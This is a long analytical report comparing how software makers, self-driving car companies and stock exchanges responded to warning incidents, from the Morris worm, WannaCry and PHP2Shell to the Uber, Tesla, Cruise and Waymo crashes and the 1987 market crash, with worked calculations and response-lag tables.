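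A comparison with Oracle, a rival database seller that had not suffered a worm like Slammer, is more convincing. David Litchfield, who had discovered the flaw that Slammer later exploited, counted the security flaws found by outside researchers that each company fixed in its databases between late 2000 and late 2006. He found 233 in Oracle's and 59 in Microsoft's, with none in Microsoft's newest version, and he credited Microsoft's result to its Security Development Lifecycle. But the products differed in size and features, and researchers (including Litchfield) may have searched Oracle's harder because the company began advertising them as "unbreakable" in late 2001. The worms and the new rules therefore probably explain only part of the gap.

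Large worms became rarer on Windows after 2004, until Conficker infected millions of machines in late 2008 and 2009. Better default settings were part of the reason, but criminals had also discovered they could make more money from infections that nobody noticed.

The new rules did not eliminate memory errors, such as buffer overflows. In 2019 Matt Miller, a Microsoft security engineer, reported that these errors still accounted for about 70 percent of the vulnerabilities the company patched each year. The share had hardly changed since 2006.

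### Patches that nobody installed

WannaCry, which struck on May 12, 2017, encrypted people's files and demanded payment to unlock them. It used an attack that the US National Security Agency had developed, reportedly kept for years, and then lost to a group that published it. Microsoft had released a patch in March. As in earlier outbreaks, the worm found plenty of machines without it:

| Worm | Patch released | Main outbreak | Time to install it |
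|---|---|---|---|
| Code Red | June 18, 2001 | July 19, 2001 | 31 days |
| Slammer | July 24, 2002 | January 25, 2003 | 185 days |
| Blaster | July 16, 2003 | August 11, 2003 | 26 days |
| WannaCry | March 14, 2017 | May 12, 2017 | 59 days |

WannaCry disrupted at least 81 of the 236 trusts that ran hospitals and other services for the National Health Service (NHS) in England, according to Britain's National Audit Office. The NHS's technology agency had told trusts to install the patch in March and again in April. Some computers ran Windows XP, which Microsoft had stopped supporting in 2014. Microsoft made a patch for XP freely available within a day or so of the outbreak. But most of the infected machines worldwide ran Windows 7, for which a free patch was available before the outbreak.

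WannaCry was already widely known when another worm, NotPetya, used the same attack six weeks later and caused billions of dollars of damage. NotPetya could also steal passwords, so a single unpatched computer could let it spread to patched computers on the same network.

Owners sometimes have good reason to wait before installing a patch, because it may contain errors. GAO found this in 1989, and also found part-time administrators who preferred to do their research and sites that did not know who managed their computers. In 2002 Steve Beattie, Crispin Cowan and colleagues tried to work out when the risk of a bad patch falls below the risk of an attack, and suggested waiting either 10 or 30 days. An owner who waited 30 days would have patched well before Slammer and WannaCry and one day before Code Red, but too late for Blaster.

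The makers responsible for these flaws had at least written patches. Without a patch, users have far fewer ways to protect themselves, as two break-ins in late 1988 show. Berkeley had sent out a patch for a flaw in a file-transfer program that October. Intruders used the flaw to enter a computer at the Mitre Corporation, which had patched many of its machines and could have prevented the break-in by patching that one too. They also broke into Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which had installed Berkeley's patch wherever it could but was still waiting for another vendor to produce one. Until then, Livermore could have kept the intruders out only by disconnecting the unpatched machines.

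### A worm in the package registry

In September 2025 a worm called Shai-Hulud spread through npm, a public registry of reusable pieces of JavaScript code called packages. It did not need to exploit a coding error. When a programmer installed an infected package, the worm looked for the programmer's publishing credentials and used them to publish infected versions of the programmer's other packages.

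GitHub, the Microsoft subsidiary that runs npm, removed more than 500 compromised packages. A week after the outbreak, it announced that it would replace long-lived publishing credentials with ones that expire quickly and require stronger proof of identity. GitHub phased in the change to give programmers time to adapt, because many used the old credentials in automated systems. In late November, while the old credentials still worked, a second version of the worm infected hundreds more packages and exposed secrets in more than 25,000 code repositories. GitHub canceled the old credentials on December 9, 12 weeks after the first outbreak, which was fast compared with earlier cases but too late to prevent the second outbreak.

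| Warning | Main change | Who made it | Kind of response | Response lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morris worm, 1988 | Patches for two flaws | Berkeley | Specific fix | 2 days |
| Morris worm, 1988 | CERT | DARPA | Course correction | 2 to 5 weeks |
| Code Red and Nimda, 2001 | Halt to Windows development | Microsoft | Restraint, for 2 months | 7 months from Code Red |
| Code Red and Nimda, 2001 | Security Development Lifecycle | Microsoft | Course correction | About 3 years |
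| Slammer and Blaster, 2003 | Firewall on by default, easier automatic patching | Microsoft | Course correction | 19 and 12 months |
| WannaCry, 2017 | Free patch for Windows XP | Microsoft | Specific fix | About a day |
| Shai-Hulud, 2025 | End of long-lived credentials | GitHub | Process change | 12 weeks |

Microsoft in 2004 and GitHub in 2025 both stopped relying on millions of people to make a careful choice. Microsoft turned on the firewall for them, and GitHub canceled credentials that programmers would otherwise have kept using.

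### Safer languages

The most effective remedy for buffer overflows is a programming language that prevents them. Such languages have existed for decades, but C and its relative C++ were faster, and companies had already written a great deal of code in them. Rust, which reached its first stable version in 2015, offers similar speed and checks most uses of memory before a program runs.

Google has published the best measurements, from its Android phone software. From about 2019 it wrote more and more of its new code in memory-safe languages, including Rust since 2021, but did not rewrite the old code. Memory-safety vulnerabilities fell from 223 in 2019 to 85 in 2022. Their share of all Android vulnerabilities fell from 76 percent in 2019 to 24 percent in 2024 and below 20 percent in 2025.

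This worked without a rewrite because most memory errors are in recent code. Programmers gradually find and fix the errors in old code, so if new code adds hardly any, the total falls. Google estimates that its C and C++ code has had about 1,000 memory-safety vulnerabilities per million lines, compared with 0.2 per million lines of Rust. The Rust figure is based on a single flaw in about five million lines, and Google caught that flaw before release. Researchers have also had less time to examine the newer code. But even if the true Rust rate were 50 times higher, it would still be 100 times lower than the rate for C and C++.

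No single worm led to this change. It came more than 30 years after the Morris worm, once companies had a practical alternative to C and had grown tired of paying to fix the same mistake. A safer language also would not have stopped Shai-Hulud.

### The PHP emergency of October 2026

PHP, the programming language behind about 70 percent of websites, is written largely in C. On October 21, 2026, its maintainers released emergency patches for two memory flaws known as PHP2Shell. In some common setups, an attacker could use the flaws to take over a server without logging in, and a flaw like that could let a worm spread.

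The maintainers had known about one of the flaws for about two years. According to the PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026), a developer found the first signs of it in 2024 while fixing something else. Somebody suggested how an attack might work, but nobody could build one, and clearer problems took priority. The security team considered several repairs, and Constantin's *A structural failure* (2026) describes the drawback of each. One would have stopped older programs from working, another would have made servers easier to knock offline, and a third would have forced changes to thousands of add-ons. The team made decisions by consensus, could not agree, and repeatedly dropped and resumed the work.

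Uncertainty about the danger mattered as much as the disagreement. Like the airlines that learned only from near misses with an obvious danger, the PHP team moved quickly once someone had demonstrated an attack. The security firm Calif began examining PHP on July 30, 2026, under an OpenAI program, and reported a working attack 12 days later. Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security*, credits AI with helping. OpenAI reported the same underlying flaw on the same day, and the PHP Foundation made the repair its top priority. The patch came out 71 days later.

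News of the flaws leaked the day before the release, and Calif accidentally published a video of its attack. Attackers may have known even earlier. Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, dates the first attempts to exploit them to October 17. Companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline as a precaution. But the mass attacks many people feared had not happened by late October, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*.

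Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, asks whether the episode was a real emergency or an overreaction. A quiet outcome is consistent with both, but patching alone probably can't explain it. Greig (2026), in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*, reports that at least 758,000 of the 5.1 million internet addresses identified as running PHP used versions too old to receive the patches. The networking company Cisco estimated that about half of all vulnerable systems might never be patched. If attackers left most of the unpatched systems alone, the flaws were probably harder to exploit on a large scale than people feared, at least in the first weeks.

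The patch was a specific fix that came about two years after the first signs. The PHP Foundation has also promised process changes. The security team is moving toward majority decisions, and a repair that stalls should now reach the foundation's leaders much sooner. It is too early to know whether these changes will last. The foundation also points to an additional security team, but it created that team in May 2026, before Calif's report, so the report can't have prompted it.

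When the foundation admitted its own failure, it also asked the companies that depend on PHP for money. Its security team is small and now receives far more reports from AI tools than before. Between July 1 and mid-October the team published 15 vulnerabilities and worked through more than 100 other reports that turned out to be invalid, duplicates or impossible to reproduce.

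## Did crashes change how automated cars are tested and sold?

Carmakers can update a car's software over the internet, so they don't have to persuade millions of owners to install a patch. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars because its Autopilot system did too little to keep drivers attentive. It had updated 98 percent of them by January 2025, according to *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator for car safety. But a fatal crash had exposed the weakness in 2016, so nearly all of the delay came before Tesla agreed to the recall.

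### Who is driving?

A driver-assistance system can steer, brake and accelerate, but a person has to watch the road constantly and be ready to take over. A self-driving car needs no supervision on the roads and in the weather its maker designed it for. Engineers divide automation into six levels, from 0 to 5. Tesla's Autopilot and its more capable Full Self-Driving (FSD) are both Level 2, which is driver assistance. Waymo's robotaxis, which carry passengers with nobody in the driver's seat, are Level 4.

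People are poor at supervising a machine that usually works, because they grow complacent and stop paying attention. Investigators found this in several of the crashes in *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations*, from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but can't force anyone to follow its recommendations. Driver-assistance crashes are therefore ambiguous warnings, since a company can blame the driver for not watching and a critic can blame the company for relying on people to do something they do badly.

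Self-driving cars have the same problem during testing, because most companies start with a human operator behind the wheel.

### Uber's test cars

On the night of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road outside a crosswalk. The car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was about 350 feet away, according to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

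The software never identified her as a pedestrian, because its designers had not allowed for people crossing outside crosswalks. It switched several times between classifying her as a vehicle and as an unknown object before settling on a bicycle. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded the record of where she had been. It therefore kept treating her as stationary or as traveling along the next lane, even though she was walking into the car's path.

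The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before braking hard, because false alarms could make the car brake hard for no reason. After that second, it would brake hard only if doing so could prevent the collision entirely. By then hard braking could not prevent it, so the car sounded an alert and began to slow gently. It hit Herzberg at about 39 mph.

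A rough calculation shows how much the delay mattered. When the software recognized the emergency, the car was moving at 19.3 meters per second (43 mph) and was about 22 meters away from her. If it had immediately braked at Uber's limit of 7 meters per second squared, its speed on reaching her would have been:

√(19.3² − 2 × 7 × 22) = 8 meters per second, or 18 mph

This is a best case, since brakes take a moment to reach full force and Uber limited how quickly that force could increase. But pedestrians are far more likely to survive a collision at 18 mph than at 39.

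The car, a Volvo, also came with its own emergency braking. Uber had switched it off during automated driving because its radar and Uber's could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's movements and found that its system would have avoided hitting her in 17 and slowed the car to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly.

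That left the operator to prevent the crash, but her phone was streaming a television show. She looked down six seconds before impact and looked up one second before. The NTSB found that her distraction was the probable cause and that Uber's poor safety management contributed. Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge Uber. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of probation.

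### What Uber knew beforehand

Uber's test cars had been in 37 crashes and other incidents while driving themselves between September 2016 and the fatal crash. These were weak warnings because in 33 of them another vehicle hit the Uber car, usually from behind, and in two a passerby vandalized it.

The warnings about operators were stronger. The NTSB found that Uber caught 18 operators breaking its phone ban between April 2017 and February 2018. It fired nine and retrained the others. Uber rarely checked for phone use, and usually did so after someone had reported a problem, so it probably missed many more violations. But in autumn 2017 it reduced the number of operators in each car from two to one, which weakened the safeguard against distraction.

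Five days before Herzberg's death, Robbie Miller, a manager in Uber's self-driving truck project, emailed executives and lawyers that cars were "routinely in accidents." He recommended cutting the fleet by up to 85 percent and stopping tests after every accident, according to BBC's *Uber told self-drive cars unsafe days before accident*. Packt reports that Miller had earlier asked Uber to investigate a near miss from November 2017, and that someone told him "incidents like that happen all of the time." The reply is close to a textbook example of normalization.

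Miller also wrote that a car was damaged nearly every other day in February 2018. That is hard to reconcile with NTSB's count of 37 incidents in 18 months, although NTSB counted only cars in automated mode. By the time the email leaked, Miller was working for a company run by an executive Uber had fired, which is a reason for some caution about how the story reached the press. But he wrote the email before the crash, so hindsight did not influence it.

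### Uber's return and exit

Uber stopped all its road tests the day after the crash. Arizona's governor suspended the company's permission to test there a week later. The state had not monitored the tests closely or collected any safety information from self-driving companies, according to IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*.

When Uber resumed testing nine months later, it drove only a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at up to 25 mph. It had restored the second operator, kept Volvo's emergency braking on, removed the one-second delay, and installed cameras that sounded a chime when an operator looked away. The software now kept the record of an object's path even after reclassifying it. Uber also created a safety department independent of the engineers developing the car, and any employee could ask for testing to stop.

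Uber changed its processes as well as fixing the specific faults. The changes lasted about two years, but Uber had expected to need four or five years to finish building its new safety management system. In December 2020 it sold the unit to Aurora, another self-driving company.

Uber probably sold its self-driving unit more because of the cost than because of the crash. Chapman and Hull (2020), in *Uber sells self-driving vehicle unit to Aurora*, report that the unit was spending roughly $500 million a year and that investors had for months been urging Uber to reconsider it. Self-driving cars were also taking longer to develop than the industry had expected. The crash and a lawsuit by Waymo had damaged the unit, but Uber did not give up on the technology, and it invested $400 million in Aurora as part of the deal.

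### Tesla and the inattentive driver

On May 7, 2016, a Tesla on Autopilot drove into a truck crossing a highway near Williston, Florida, killing the Tesla's driver. The truck should have been visible for at least seven seconds, but neither the car nor the driver braked. Tesla responded that September with an update that shut off Autopilot for the rest of a trip if the driver kept ignoring warnings.

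NHTSA closed its investigation in January 2017 without finding a defect (NHTSA, *Automatic vehicle control systems*, 2017). It concluded that Tesla had considered how drivers might misuse the system and had dealt with the risk.

The NTSB disagreed, and in September 2017 it recommended that Tesla and five other carmakers prevent drivers from using such systems on roads they were not designed for, and find better ways to check that drivers are paying attention. Autopilot checked attention mainly by detecting hands on the steering wheel, but a driver can hold the wheel without looking at the road.

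The other five companies replied, but Tesla had still not formally responded four years later, when NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy wrote to its chief executive, Elon Musk (Krisher, 2021, *NTSB chair wants Tesla to limit where Autopilot can operate*). Tesla did make Autopilot's warnings more frequent (Claims Journal, 2020), but it argued that limits on where the system worked made no sense for driver assistance, because the driver decides where it is safe to use.

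In March 2018, a Tesla on Autopilot steered into a highway barrier in Mountain View, California, and killed its driver, who had probably been playing a game on his phone. The NTSB blamed the system's limitations and ineffective monitoring as well as the driver, ISHN reports. A year later, in Delray Beach, Florida, another Tesla drove under a truck crossing its path, almost exactly as in the 2016 crash. The driver had turned on Autopilot about ten seconds earlier. This crash suggests that the 2016 update had not fixed the underlying problem. The update penalized drivers for ignoring repeated warnings, which could do little about someone who looked away for ten seconds.

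### The 2023 recall

NHTSA began investigating Autopilot again in August 2021, after Teslas had hit parked emergency vehicles about a dozen times. The following month, Tesla sent out a software update to help its cars recognize emergency lights, without filing a recall. Fortune (2021) reported that NHTSA objected, saying a company must file a recall even if it repairs a safety defect over the internet. A recall notice puts the defect on public record and lets the regulator check the repair, even when no car has to visit a workshop. Tesla began filing recalls for such updates within weeks.

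The investigation grew to cover 956 crashes. NHTSA set aside 489, mostly because it lacked data, another vehicle was to blame, or Autopilot was off. NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) sorts the other 467 into three groups:

- 211 in which the front of the Tesla hit something that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or hit less hard
- 145 in which the car left a slippery road
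- 111 in which the driver accidentally switched off the steering and the car left the road.

At least 13 of the crashes were fatal and involved foreseeable misuse by the driver. NHTSA concluded that Autopilot encouraged drivers to trust it more than its weak monitoring of them justified. Seven years earlier, the agency had found Tesla's precautions against misuse adequate.

Tesla filed the recall on December 12, 2023, and conceded that Autopilot's controls "may not be sufficient to prevent driver misuse" in some circumstances, as quoted by AutoInformed. The update made warnings more prominent and added checks on drivers, but it did not limit automatic steering to highways, a restriction NTSB had wanted. Four months later, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the recall had gone far enough, according to Hope (2024), in *Tesla Faces New Probe Into Autopilot Recall*. By then, Tesla had reported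 about 20 more crashes in updated cars. Part of the remedy was optional and easy for drivers to reverse.

The recall was a specific fix for a problem that had been visible for more than seven years. Tesla seems unlikely to have filed the recall without the investigation.

Juries have disagreed about who is to blame. Two in California sided with Tesla in 2023. In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found Tesla one-third responsible for a 2019 crash in Key Largo. A driver using Autopilot had reached for a dropped phone, and his car killed a 22-year-old woman standing beside the road. The jury ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla blamed the driver, who had his foot on the accelerator, and said it would appeal. It has settled several similar cases, which suggests that lawsuits now put more financial pressure on the company than they did in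 2017.

### Does Autopilot make driving safer?

Tesla's main defense is that its technology prevents more crashes than it causes. If so, restricting Autopilot could lead to more deaths. Tesla reported one crash for every 6.36 million miles driven with Autopilot in the third quarter of 2025, compared with a US average of one per 702,000 miles. That would make Autopilot about nine times safer.

The comparison is misleading because people use Autopilot mostly on highways, which have fewer crashes per mile than city streets. Suppose that Autopilot has no effect at all, and that every driver has 0.25 crashes per million miles on highways and 2 on other roads. If 95 percent of Autopilot miles but only 30 percent of ordinary miles are on highways, the crash rates per million miles are:

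With Autopilot: (0.95 × 0.25) + (0.05 × 2) = 0.34

Without Autopilot: (0.30 × 0.25) + (0.70 × 2) = 1.48

Autopilot could look more than four times safer even if it did nothing. Teslas are also newer than the average car, and Tesla counts mainly crashes serious enough to set off airbags or similar devices, while the national figure includes many milder ones. Noah Goodall, a transportation researcher in Virginia, adjusted earlier Tesla figures for road type and drivers' ages and found that most of the apparent advantage disappeared. Tesla's figures therefore can't establish how safe Autopilot is, though this doesn't mean that it is dangerous.

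An official statistic was also unreliable. In its 2017 report NHTSA calculated that crash rates fell by almost 40 percent after Tesla installed Autosteer, the steering part of Autopilot. According to a footnote, the figures covered all miles driven after installation, including those with the system off. The statistics firm Quality Control Systems sued for the data, and in 2019 it published a more serious objection, that some or all of the miles driven before installation were missing for most of the cars. NHTSA had in effect counted the missing miles as zero while still counting the crashes, which made driving before Autosteer look more dangerous than it was. Among the 5,714 cars with complete records, the crash rate rose by 59 percent after installation. That subset was small and perhaps unrepresentative, so the increase is poor evidence that Autosteer caused crashes, but the analysis left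 little reason to believe the 40 percent improvement.

### From driver assistance to robotaxis

Tesla has meanwhile expanded its automation. In June 2025, it started a small robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, at first with an employee in the passenger seat. That October, NHTSA began investigating about 2.88 million cars equipped with FSD after reports of cars running red lights and driving into oncoming lanes, according to Sina's *288万辆特斯拉被调查* (2026).

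On September 3, 2026, Tesla began commercial service there with the Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals. The same day, NHTSA opened an audit of how Tesla had certified that the car met federal safety standards (*Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*, 2026). A month later, the agency began considering a petition, based largely on three videos, that accuses Tesla's robotaxis of speeding in school zones (*Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones*, 2026). Neither the audit nor the petition review is a finding against Tesla.

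Removing the driver solves the problem of inattentive drivers, but it leaves nobody in the car to correct the software's mistakes. Most Tesla customers still have to supervise their cars. In October, *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median* (Lambert, 2026) reported that a Tesla with driver assistance engaged had crossed a highway median in New Jersey and killed a man. The next month, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) identified three more deadly crashes in federal records.

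### What mandatory crash reports added

Those records exist because NHTSA ordered companies in June 2021 to report serious crashes that happen while an automated system is on or within 30 seconds of its use. Makers of self-driving cars must also report many minor crashes.

The Tesla investigations show the difference this made. In the 2016 investigation, NHTSA had no complaints from owners and had to subpoena crash data from Tesla. The later investigation began with about a dozen crashes and ended with 956, which showed a pattern in incidents that a company could have explained away one at a time. Of the 467 crashes that NHTSA considered relevant, 421 had appeared in reports under the order or in the news, while owners had complained about only 12.

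The reports have three major weaknesses. They don't include the number of miles driven, so nobody can calculate crash rates from them alone. Teslas send crash data to the company automatically, while other makers may never hear of a crash, which makes Tesla look worse in comparison. Companies can also ask NHTSA to withhold details as confidential business information. The public versions of Tesla's reports omit the description of what happened, and often leave it unclear whether Autopilot or FSD was on.

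In June 2025 NHTSA loosened its crash-reporting rules. Companies now have five days to report the most serious crashes, up from one. They no longer have to report a driver-assistance crash just because a car was towed, and they must report minor self-driving crashes only if damage exceeds $1,000. The change reduced paperwork, but it also removed from the reports many less harmful crashes that could serve as warnings.

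### Cruise and the missing 20 feet

On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and knocked her into the path of a robotaxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM). The robotaxi braked but hit her, then stopped. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the car tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

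The next day, Cruise employees who knew about the dragging met California officials but didn't mention it. According to a law firm that Cruise later hired, they meant to show it in a video rather than describe it, but a poor internet connection interrupted the video. The firm found no deliberate plan to deceive but blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude toward regulators. Cruise also left the dragging out of its first written reports to NHTSA.

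California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24, partly because it believed Cruise had withheld part of the video. Two days later Cruise halted driverless service nationwide. It updated the software in 950 cars, its chief executive resigned, and it dismissed nine other leaders. In 2024 Cruise admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine.

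Cruise hired a new safety chief and resumed some testing with human drivers, but in December 2024 GM stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis after spending more than $10 billion on the company. GM cited growing competition and the time and money needed to expand the business. The crash had contributed to both, since Waymo kept operating in the same city while Cruise's cars were off the road and Cruise earned almost nothing.

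Cruise had a warning before the dragging. In August 2023, after one of its robotaxis collided with a fire truck, it agreed to halve its San Francisco fleet at the state's request. This left fewer cars that could fail, but did not change how they would behave after hitting someone.

### Waymo's recalls

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, has responded to minor crashes faster than Tesla responded to deaths. In December 2023 two of its robotaxis in Phoenix hit the same pickup truck minutes apart. A tow truck was pulling the pickup at an odd angle, and Waymo's software misjudged where the pickup would go. Nobody was hurt. Waymo began installing a fix nine days later and filed a recall in February 2024. It issued further recalls after one car hit a utility pole and others hit gates and chains.

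Each of these was a specific fix, and Waymo's handling of school buses has shown the limits of that approach. American drivers must stop when a school bus has its red lights flashing, because children may be crossing. NHTSA began investigating Waymo in October 2025 after a video from Atlanta showed one of the company's cars driving around a stopped bus. Waymo finished updating its fleet's software on November 17, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), and filed a recall in December covering 3,067 vehicles.

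The violations continued, and Austin's school district asked Waymo to stop operating near schools while buses were loading and unloading. Waymo refused. *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026) reports that Austin's schools have recorded 19 violations and Atlanta's six. In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update had worked, noting that most of the incidents it knew of came afterward (Coglianese, 2026, *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*).

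Waymo's first fix clearly didn't solve the problem, and the company kept driving near schools while it tried again. It is unclear whether the fix reduced violations or made them more common, because NHTSA has not published the total, Waymo's fleet has grown, and more people were watching for violations after the first reports. Waymo says it has received no school-bus citations since March 2026, which might mean that later changes worked.

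### Is Waymo safer than a human driver?

Waymo's evidence is better than Tesla's because it compares Waymo's cars with human drivers in the same cities and on similar roads. A peer-reviewed study by Waymo researchers covered 56.7 million miles driven without a human driver up to January 2025. It found 85 percent fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths than human drivers would have had, and 92 percent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. Waymo's update, which covered 127 million miles up to September 2025, put the reduction in serious crashes at about 90 percent.

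Waymo produced these figures itself, and they depend on estimates of how many human crashes go unreported. A study with the insurer Swiss Re largely avoids the underreporting problem by counting insurance claims. It found that Waymo's cars had two injury claims over 25.3 million miles, while human drivers would have had about 26 over the same distance. Waymo staff coauthored that study too, but small errors in the human benchmark could not explain so large a gap.

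Deaths are too rare for the same confidence. Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, has long argued that Waymo had not driven enough miles to show it causes fewer of them. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND worked out in 2016 how many miles a fleet would need. American drivers then had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95 percent confidence that its rate is no higher, a fleet without a single death must drive:

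3.0 / 1.09 × 100 million = 275 million miles

The 3.0 is minus the natural logarithm of 0.05, the 5 percent chance of error. Any death raises the required distance, and each major software update makes it less certain that the old miles still count. The 127 million miles to September 2025 were therefore too few, though Waymo has driven many more since. A low average injury rate can also hide a specific danger. Waymo's cars may injure far fewer people overall and still be worse than careful human drivers around school buses.

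### The crash, the regulator or the money?

| Warning | Main response | Kind of response | Response lag | Main pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uber's minor incidents and phone violations, 2016–2018 | Firing or retraining operators | No lasting change | Not applicable | None |
| Herzberg's death, 2018 | Halt to Uber's road tests | Restraint, for 9 months | 1 day | The crash |
| Herzberg's death, 2018 | Second operator, emergency braking, safety department | Process change, until the 2020 sale | 9 months | The crash and its investigation |
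| Tesla crash in Williston, 2016 | Autopilot shuts off if drivers ignore warnings | Specific fix | 4 months | The crash |
| Tesla crashes, from 2016 | Recall to strengthen warnings | Specific fix | 7 years and 7 months | NHTSA |
| Cruise dragging, 2023 | Halt to driverless service | Restraint | 22 days | California |
| Waymo collisions with a towed truck, 2023 | Software update | Specific fix | 9 days to begin | The crash |
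| Waymo school-bus violations, 2025 | Software update | Specific fix, apparently incomplete | About 1 month from the federal inquiry | NHTSA |

Crashes led to quick responses when the company accepted that its own car was at fault. When Tesla could blame the driver, stronger action came only after a regulator with hundreds of crash reports intervened. NTSB identified Tesla's problem six years before the recall but could not require a fix. It also recommended that NHTSA require companies to submit safety plans before testing self-driving cars, and that NHTSA evaluate those plans. NTSB notes that the plans are still voluntary and that NHTSA does not evaluate them.

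California could act against Cruise within weeks because Cruise needed a state permit to operate. Arizona had no comparable permit system in 2018, although its governor could still order Uber off the road.

Companies ended their self-driving programs mainly for financial reasons. Argo AI, a self-driving company backed by Ford and Volkswagen, had no crash like Uber's or Cruise's, but its owners closed it in October 2022 because profits seemed too far away. Uber and GM might well have left the business without a crash, though probably later. Neither exit counts as restraint, since both companies left mainly because of the cost, and GM moved some of Cruise's engineers to its own driver-assistance system.

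## Did market crashes change how trading algorithms are controlled?

After crashes in 1987 and 2010, stock exchanges introduced automatic halts and price limits that have lasted. An exchange can stop every program that trades on it within seconds because all their orders pass through its computers, a kind of control no car regulator has. The firms that run these programs have changed less, and mostly after losing money or under pressure from regulators.

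### How selling feeds on itself

In automated trading, a program sets the timing, size or price of orders and sends them. Some programs only split a large order into small ones to disturb the market less. High-frequency traders use programs that buy and sell within a fraction of a second to profit from tiny price movements. If programs sell when prices fall, their sales lower prices further, which can make other programs sell too.

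Suppose that every $1 billion of sales lowers share prices by 1 percent, and that programs respond to every 1 percent fall by selling another $600 million. A pension fund then sells $2 billion of shares for reasons of its own. Prices fall 2 percent, so the programs sell $1.2 billion. That lowers prices by another 1.2 percent, so they sell $720 million more, and so on. Each round is 0.6 times the size of the one before, and the total fall is:

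2 / (1 − 0.6) = 5 percent

If such programs become more popular and sell $900 million for every 1 percent fall, the same first sale leads to a much larger drop:

2 / (1 − 0.9) = 20 percent

At $1 billion or more the rounds stop shrinking, and prices keep falling until new buyers arrive or somebody stops the trading.

A halt can help by giving people time to notice that shares have become cheap. Say the exchange stops trading in the second case after one round of program selling, when prices are down 3.8 percent. During the pause enough buyers arrive that $1 billion of sales now lowers prices by only half a percent. The programs' next sale, of $1.62 billion, then lowers prices by 0.81 percent, and each later round is 0.45 times the size of the one before:

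3.8 + 0.81 / (1 − 0.45) = 5.3 percent

The halt has prevented about three-quarters of the fall. But it could make the fall worse if it frightens buyers away or makes people rush to sell before the next halt.

### October 1987

In the 1980s many American pension funds bought a service called portfolio insurance. A computer model calculated how much of a fund's money should be in shares at each level of the market, and the fund sold as prices fell. It usually sold index futures, contracts whose value follows a group of shares, because they were quicker and cheaper to trade than the shares. Other traders then bought the cheap futures and sold the underlying shares, which spread the selling to the stock market. A former investigator recalls in Stories.Finance's *Investigating the 1987 Stock Market Crash* that such strategies covered $60 billion to $90 billion of shares.

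Each fund assumed it would find buyers when it needed them, but all the funds would need them at the same time. By Friday, October 16, 1987, share prices had fallen enough that the models called for at least $12 billion of sales, but the funds had sold less than $4 billion, according to Lindsey and Pecora in *10 Years After*. Other traders could see that more selling was coming and tried to sell first. On Monday the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large companies, fell 22.6 percent.

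The Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms (1988), usually known as the Brady commission, blamed portfolio insurers and a few mutual funds for much of the damage. It found that three insurers sold just under $2 billion of shares that Monday, about a tenth of all share trading by value, and that three sold futures equivalent to another $2.8 billion, about a seventh of futures trading. That was a lot for so few sellers, but perhaps not enough to explain the whole crash. The economist Richard Roll pointed out in 1988 that most other national markets fell further than the American one that month, though few of them had much program trading.

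The commission recommended automatic trading halts, or circuit breakers, across the markets for shares, futures and options. These would replace disorderly, improvised halts like those of October 20, which exchanges had called partly in response to rumors that others were about to close. The exchanges adopted circuit breakers in October 1988, a year after the crash. Trading would stop for an hour if the Dow fell 250 points, then about 12 percent, and for two hours if it fell 400.

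Many pension funds also stopped using portfolio insurance. This restraint required little concern for the wider market, because the product had failed to protect its buyers.

The halts had a design flaw. Their thresholds were set in points, and the Dow rose much faster than the thresholds did, although officials had expected to review them every quarter. A fall of only 4.5 percent triggered the first halt, on October 27, 1997. Trading resumed after 30 minutes, prices fell quickly to the next threshold, and the market closed early. The President's Working Group on Financial Markets (1998) found that trading had not needed to stop that day, and that fear of an early close may have sped up the fall. In April 1998 the exchanges switched to percentages and set the lowest threshold at 10 percent.

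### A week in August 2007

Between August 7 and 9, 2007, many hedge funds that picked shares by computer lost large amounts of money, while the overall market moved much less. The economists Amir Khandani and Andrew Lo later tested a simple strategy of the kind these funds used. The strategy would have lost almost 7 percent in three days and regained most of that on the fourth. A fund that had borrowed heavily would have lost several times as much and might have had to sell before the recovery.

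Khandani and Lo's explanation was that one large fund had sold in a hurry, which caused losses at other funds holding similar shares and forced them to sell as well. They could not confirm this because funds keep their holdings secret. Goldman Sachs and outside investors put $3 billion into one of the bank's funds that month.

In August 2007, the feedback loop of 1987 recurred in a part of the market that few outsiders could see. No new trading rule followed. Some funds probably borrowed less afterward, but the financial crisis soon gave them other reasons to do so, so no known change can be attributed to August 2007.

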